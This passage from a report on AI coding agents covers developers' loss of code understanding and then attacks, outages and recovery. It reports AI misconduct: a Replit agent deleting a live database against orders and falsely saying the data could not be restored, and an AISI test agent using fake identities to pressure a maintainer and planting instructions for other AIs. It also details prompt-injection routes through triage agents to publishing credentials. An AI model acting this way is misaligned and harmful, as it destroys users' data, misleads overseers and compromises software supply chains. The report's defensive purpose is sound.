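| General skill | Lower quiz scores after one task (Shen and Tamkin), but mixed results among students | Bainbridge's argument from other industries |
| Knowledge of one program | Much weaker understanding of code that an agent wrote (Balepur and colleagues) | A small loss in a mixed group that included some professionals (Oertel and colleagues) |

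The right-hand column is the important one for most existing projects, but it is nearly empty. None of these experiments followed experienced maintainers of a large program for months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments are small, and companies' usage records cover what people produced but not what they learned.

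Some developers say AI has taught them things. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% of whom described work that had previously been beyond their reach. These accounts are self-reported, and Microsoft sells Copilot. They are also compatible with the experiments, since a developer can learn to work in more areas while understanding each less deeply.

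Lost knowledge of a program is easier to repair than a lack of skill. A skilled maintainer who has forgotten how the calendar program stores birthdays can read the code again. Somebody who never learned to read unfamiliar code can't do this, and may need years to catch up. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew more about web development beforehand understood their own code better, whether or not they had an agent. A team can therefore rely on its senior members' skill for a long time. But they may retire after a decade in which nobody else acquired that skill, including the newcomers whom some projects now turn away.

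### Why the loss might not matter

A sceptic can argue that people never understood all of a large program. Developers use libraries they haven't read and compile their code into machine instructions that almost nobody reads. Many companies run code whose authors left long ago, and most of it works. An agent improves on this because it can read any part within minutes and explain it at whatever level the developer needs, which an absent author can't do. If people can regain their understanding of any part when they need it, keeping it in their heads may be wasteful.

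The sceptic is right about individuals. But as Tavantzis and colleagues point out, gaps in one person's knowledge do little harm if a colleague can fill them, and the problem starts when nobody can. Suppose each of seven engineers knows a random 30% of a program. The share that none of them knows is

0.7⁷ ≈ 8%

If each engineer's knowledge falls to 10%, the share becomes

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

If each person loses a moderate amount of knowledge, there can therefore be nearly half the program that nobody on the team understands. In real teams, knowledge isn't distributed at random. Seven engineers who each knew a different 10% of the program could cover 70% of it together, but each of those parts would then depend on one person.

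The comparison with libraries is partly convincing. A popular library usually has an author who understands it, thousands of users who report its faults, and a documented interface. A company's own agent-written code may have none of these. The difference is shrinking, because agents now write parts of many libraries too. A team can contain the problem by treating an agent-written module like a library and keeping it behind a small, well-tested interface. People can then use the module without knowing its internals, and replace it if nobody can repair it.

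Compilers are a weaker comparison. A programming language defines what each statement means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. Compilers have bugs, as the Utah researchers showed, but anyone can compare a compiler's output with the definition. A request such as "show appointments in local time" leaves open whether an appointment made in Paris should move when the user lands in New York, so the agent has to choose. Developers also keep the source code and compile it again after each change, whereas a team that gives an agent the same request twice may get two programs that behave differently. A specification precise enough to prevent this would make the comparison fair, but people would then have to understand the specification.

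The sceptic's best point is that agents can explain code. Storey (2026) accepts, in a follow-up to her first post, that deliberate use of AI may make the mental work of development more visible. Ahmad's *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) analyses students' project diaries, which include cases where AI helped students understand their code and others where they accepted it as a black box. Explanations of what code does are also easy to check. If an agent says a function returns 13:00 for a certain input, the developer can run the function with that input.

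Explanations of why the code is the way it is are much harder to check. If nobody recorded the reason for storing birthdays as plain dates, an agent can only guess, and a wrong guess may sound as convincing as a right one. KubeStellar's agent accurately explained a confusing label to a user but defended a design that may have needed changing. A diagnosis can also depend on several explanations. If it needs six, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, there is only a 74% chance that all six are right.

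People therefore need to understand some of the software themselves, not just be able to ask about it. A reasonable aim is for at least two people to be able to explain each part where a mistake would be serious, and for the team to be skilled enough to learn the rest when necessary.

### Practices that may preserve understanding

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. They found proposals for smaller changes, written records of design decisions, checks that developers understand a change, and regular knowledge sharing. They did not test whether these practices work.

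The most relevant evidence supports having a developer explain a change before merging it, though this evidence is weak. The two participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial who questioned the assistant about its code did best. In a study of 15 people by Qiao and others, which Oertel and colleagues cite, those who often checked Copilot's work also understood the existing code better. Students in *(Im)Paired Programming* who pasted in the task as their prompt or automatically accepted edits understood less. All three results are correlations, so careful people may simply have checked more and learned more.

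Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand every AI-generated change before release. That would rule out unread code, but a team could apply the rule only to risky changes. A developer could show this understanding by explaining the change to a colleague, which takes perhaps three minutes, or an hour a day if the developer's agents open 20 pull requests daily. The developer should explain it without looking at the agent's summary, and the colleague should ask what the change might break. Otherwise the developer can repeat the agent's description without having understood it.

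Smaller changes are easier to explain. Seven of the people whom Oertel and colleagues interviewed had started asking for less code at a time for this reason. In the same experiment, participants who kept more of the model's lines took longer to find faults, but nobody varied the size of the changes to test whether size was the cause. A series of small changes can also hide a large decision. For example, ten harmless edits might move all the calendar's data to a new format without anyone considering whether that was wise.

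People should write down the reasons for design decisions when they make them. A one-sentence explanation takes a minute to write and could prevent a serious mistake years later. An agent can tidy the wording, but if it works out the reasons afterwards from the code, it may invent them. Written reasons also have limits. In Naur's compiler example, a group extending another group's compiler had detailed design documents and still misjudged the design. Experiments on documentation for agents measured whether agents completed tasks, not what people understood.

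Two tools are meant to make such records easier to use. Storey's *Cognitive Tours* (2026) presents a prototype for guided paths through a program, which connect a user's need to the design decision, the code and the tests. AI helps find outdated steps, while people decide what matters and write the account. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) shows an agent-written project as a graph. Oertel and colleagues report that, in a small test with 16 people, it shifted participants' understanding towards how the components relate, which people need to know to predict what a change will affect.

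Reading critical code on a schedule is untested, but it would take little time. Suppose 20,000 lines of a program handle passwords, payments and stored data, and two people read each line every six months at 500 lines an hour. That takes 80 hours every six months, or less than half an hour a week for each of seven engineers. But reading doesn't guarantee understanding. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators write down instrument values to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reader who has to explain the code to a colleague afterwards is more likely to pay attention.

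Repair drills without agents follow most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested that operators briefly run the plant by hand each shift or practise on a simulator. A software team can put an old bug back into a copy of the program, switch off the agents, and ask a maintainer to find it. Planted faults worked well as a measure of understanding in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, but none of the studies here tested whether such drills preserve skill. Half a day of drills a month would take about 2.5% of a developer's time. Bainbridge also warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the drills should teach a general approach to diagnosis rather than the answers to particular bugs. Team members should take turns, because the best debugger probably needs the practice least.

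## Attacks, outages and recovery

When a program fails, somebody has to find the cause and fix it, even if agents wrote the code and nobody on the team has read it. The cause may be an ordinary bug, an attacker who took control of one of the project's agents, or an engineer who followed an agent's bad advice.

### Why a triage agent is a target

A triage agent reads issues that anyone can write, so some of the text may be hostile. The agent can also take actions such as running commands, and the job it runs in may have access to secrets, such as the tokens (long strings that work like passwords) that let a program publish releases. When the same process has hostile text, secrets and the ability to act, a stranger can use the agent's access by opening an issue. An agent without access to secrets can't leak them, and one that reads only the maintainers' own text is unlikely to receive hostile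 instructions.

This attack, called prompt injection, also threatens review agents. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same context, so it may treat a sentence in a bug report as an instruction. Aikido, which sells security software, found this weakness in real projects' GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs triggered by events in a repository.

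Newer models resist injection better, but not reliably. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers can make more attempts for free by opening more issues. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.24% of the time, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 91% chance. Attacks on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded within ten attempts 58.4% of the time, and a project may well choose a small, cheap model for routine work like sorting issues. Neither model is the newest any longer, but the security company Wiz, in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, advises projects to assume that an attacker who controls the input will succeed. Wiz counts over 12,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's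 agent.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude analysed every new issue and could run commands. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that this workflow couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the workflow that published a new test version each night. An attacker who took over the issue-analysing agent could leave altered files in the cache. The nightly workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials, would then load those files. Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, adds in *Clinejection* that the credentials for the nightly versions could also publish Cline's main releases.

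Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published his findings on 9 February. The team then removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The team checked an npm page that showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February an unknown person used that token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program.

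The false version differed from the previous one only in an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source AI assistant. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats another blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads, though one machine can download a package more than once. Rizwan calls the addition harmless, but LWN's summary describes OpenClaw as an agent with full access to the system, and users had not agreed to install it. The attacker could have added something much worse.

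Cline has since removed the triage agent, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its permanent npm tokens with temporary ones. In June, GitHub closed this route more widely by preventing workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the main branch's cache, though they can still read it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, GitHub, 2026).

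### Weaknesses in Claude Code and Codex workflows

Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub workflow could expose credentials. The workflow hid secrets from the commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool could still read files containing them, including the key that the project used to pay for Claude. Anthropic blocked access to those files after Microsoft reported the problem. Microsoft investigated because it had seen people attempt injections in public repositories.

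OpenAI also used an agent to label issues in its Codex repository. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) claim that, starting from this agent, they gained control over the publication of OpenAI's official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. They work for Depi, which sells protection against such attacks.

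Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, describes a more limited result. Worty and Madder ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment, with looser sandbox settings than OpenAI's public configuration. They did not publish a malicious version, and no one has proven that the whole attack would have worked on OpenAI's project. In response to the report, OpenAI replaced the agent with a model that has no tools for running commands. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the real package.

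### An attacker that was also an agent

In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5, began attacking workflows in public repositories. StepSecurity, a security vendor, says the account attacked at least seven targets and ran its own code in at least six, while InfoQ (2026) reports that it did so in five of seven. In awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, the account refined its attack over 18 hours and stole a token that let it push commits and merge pull requests.

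Datadog was one of the targets, and its case suggests that AI was not the weakest part of these systems. The attacker opened two issues containing instructions for Datadog's triage agent, which ran on Claude. The agent recognised both as attacks and continued sorting issues. A few hours earlier, an ordinary workflow with no AI had executed a file name in a pull request as a command, which ran the attacker's code, so removing the triage agent would not have prevented the break-in.

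Datadog's review agent, which watched for malicious changes, raised an alert within about half a minute. But on the attacker's second attempt, the code ran 15 seconds after the pull request opened, too soon for anyone to intervene. Existing permissions limited the damage. The attacker pushed one harmless commit to a new branch but could not change the main branch or the releases, and the workflow had no critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix the same day.

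### A maintainer under pressure

In July 2026, an agent being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The refusal shows that a person who reads a change with suspicion can stop an attack that combines malicious code with a campaign to get it approved, but not how often maintainers would refuse. The same tactic has worked on people before. In 2022, accounts that investigators believe were fake urged the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program found in most Linux systems, to share control. His new co-maintainer added a back door in 2024.

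AISI had given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, so the case is also weak evidence of how often released models would do this. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. In a project where agents approve merges, the agent would have had to convince only another model. The agent had already planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

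### Outages and lost data

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. For six hours customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much AI contributed to the outages.

The newspaper saw two versions of an internal document. According to Fortune (2026), the earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and somebody deleted those words before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

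Amazon admits the bad advice, so it can count as established. But according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company also says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. Both statements can be true if "cause" means the missing safeguard. A fuller description would be that an agent's advice led to the error and the missing safeguard let it become an outage. Whether AI contributed to the other incidents remains disputed.

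Accounts also conflict on the approval rule that supposedly followed. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they do not. The Decoder also mentions reports that Amazon's coding tools may have contributed to two earlier outages at AWS, its cloud business. Amazon says AWS had no part in the March incidents. To settle whether AI-assisted changes lead to more incidents than other changes, Amazon would have to publish the number of changes of each kind and how many incidents followed them.

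In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a program that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent had permission to delete live data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

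### What each defence stops

Some defences keep hostile text away from agents that can do harm. Others limit the harm after an agent has obeyed such text.

A project can separate the agent that reads public text from anything that can change the project. In an example from Hamsen and colleagues, an agent that labels pull requests may read only a file containing the title and write only to another file. An ordinary script then checks that the agent wrote one of three permitted words, and only the final step, which applies the label, holds the GitHub token. A successful injection can at worst choose the wrong label. Separation is harder in a software factory, where one agent's findings become the next agent's instructions. If the triage agent copies hostile text from a stranger into a specification, that text reaches the agent that writes the code. The handover therefore needs either a narrow,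 fixed format or a person to read it.

A triage agent that reproduces bugs has to run code, so restricting it to a fixed list of words won't work. It needs a sandbox, but a sandbox can leave gaps. In the Claude Code case, the limits applied to one of the agent's tools but not another. In Depi's test, the secrets were outside the sandbox but on the same machine, in the program that ran the job, and the agent could still reach them. Running the agent on a temporary machine with no project secrets is safer.

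Limiting a credential's permissions and lifetime reduces the damage a thief can do with it. npm's Trusted Publishing, available since July 2025, gives a release workflow a credential that expires within minutes. If Cline had used only this, there would have been no permanent token for the team to overlook. However, npm identified the project by its repository's name, so anyone who registered a name that a maintainer had abandoned could publish that maintainer's package. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has fixed this flaw (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). A short lifetime also doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the release workflow, because he can use the credential as soon as the workflow receives it.

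Requiring a person to approve each release stops a hijacked workflow from publishing on its own. Cline's unauthorized version would have been easy to reject, because it differed from the previous package only in its version number and one added instruction. But an approval step in Cline's own workflow would not have stopped the attacker, who published straight to npm with a stolen token, so the registry has to enforce the approval.

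Files that control how a project builds and publishes its software need stricter protection than its other files. In September 2026 somebody used a maintainer's account to rewrite an npm package's release workflow so that it would publish unattended, and then released malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* adds that the release had valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. Provenance can't show whether the source code was malicious. Requiring a second person to approve changes to release files would have stopped an attacker with only one account, unless that account could turn off the requirement. A lone maintainer can use a physical security key for a similar purpose.

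In October, two accounts added a file named "security-audit" to repositories they could modify. The file did no auditing and stole credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that researchers found it in tens of thousands of repositories. A reviewer who trusts file names would let such a file through. The protected list should also include agents' instruction and configuration files. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes self-spreading malware that exploited the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor in May and June.

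A project can also refuse any outside package version less than, say, a day old. Cline's false version was the latest for about eight hours, and the September malware for 36 minutes. SC Media describes a malicious Python package that an Anthropic model published during an evaluation. It ran on 15 systems in about an hour. A one-day wait would have kept out all three. The wait works only if somebody detects the problem before it ends. It also delays security fixes, so a person should be able to make exceptions.

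The package manager should enforce the delay, because agents install so many packages. Bloom Security, which found the npm flaw, estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. That figure excludes the packages' dependencies.

### Recovering a program nobody has read

Suppose users of the calendar program report on a Monday that appointments have moved by an hour. Over the previous five working days, seven engineers' agents merged 700 pull requests, or 20 per engineer per day, and nobody has read most of them.

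The team should first stop releases and switch off every agent that can merge, including any that would start repairing the fault on its own, so that the code doesn't change while people investigate it. The team then copies the data and restores the last good version. Restoring that version requires no knowledge of the code, but it doesn't repair the data. The old version will still display any wrong times the faulty version saved, and it may not be able to read the data if the faulty version changed its format.

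Next, somebody turns one user's report into a test that should pass on the old version and fail on the new one. If the old version now fails too, the cause is probably outside the code, for example in a service the program uses. Otherwise, the team can find the responsible change by testing the version halfway between the two, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the fault, and so on. For 700 changes this takes about ten tests. An unreliable test can lead the search to the wrong change. If it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35%. Running it five times on each version and taking the majority raises the chance to 92%.

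An agent can then read the responsible change and the records of the failure, and propose a cause. It should also have to predict something that nobody has checked yet. Suppose it concludes that the phone app converts each appointment's time twice. Appointments made in the app should then have the wrong time, while those made on the website should be right. A person can check 20 of each without reading any code. If the prediction is correct, that is stronger evidence for the proposed cause than a second agent's agreement. The prediction should be about the running program, because a document can be out of date, as Amazon's wiki was.

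Someone should read the repair before it is released, because this part of the code has just failed. The team then adds the test that reproduced the fault to the permanent tests, with a note explaining the cause. The team still needs to correct the wrong appointments, and should try the correction on a copy of the data first.

After an attack, the records may contain the attacker's text, so the same injection could deceive an agent that investigates them. That agent should have no access to secrets, and the agent that the attacker deceived should stay off. Cline's developers also had to find out whether anyone had altered earlier releases. They compared every npm package published during the exposure, file by file, with the source code it should have come from, and matched releases elsewhere to authorised workflow runs. They found no other false version. A team can make these checks without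 understanding the code, provided it has kept the records and can trust the source.

### What to prepare in advance

| Task during recovery | What the team needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Stop merges and releases | A switch that works without any agent, and a person on call who may use it |
| Go back to an earlier version | Recent versions ready to install, and backups that somebody has restored successfully |
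| Find the responsible change | Small merges, and a record of the source code, agent and model behind each release |
| Cut off a stolen credential | A list of credentials and what each can do, with a way to test that a revoked one no longer works |
| Learn of the problem and warn others | An address for reports that somebody reads, and contacts for users and authorities |
| Investigate without the usual agent | Another supplier's agent that the team has tried on this code, and people who have practised repairs by hand |

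Datadog's incident instructions include checking which secrets a workflow can reach, what its token allows, and whether an attacker could overwrite source code or releases. A team can make these checks for each workflow before an incident and remove unnecessary access. Cline now requires its developers to test a revoked credential directly, because a management page misled them in February.

Maintainers also need to practise restoring backups. When Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, he tried anyway and got the data back. Someone who had practised the restoration would have known at once that the agent was wrong.
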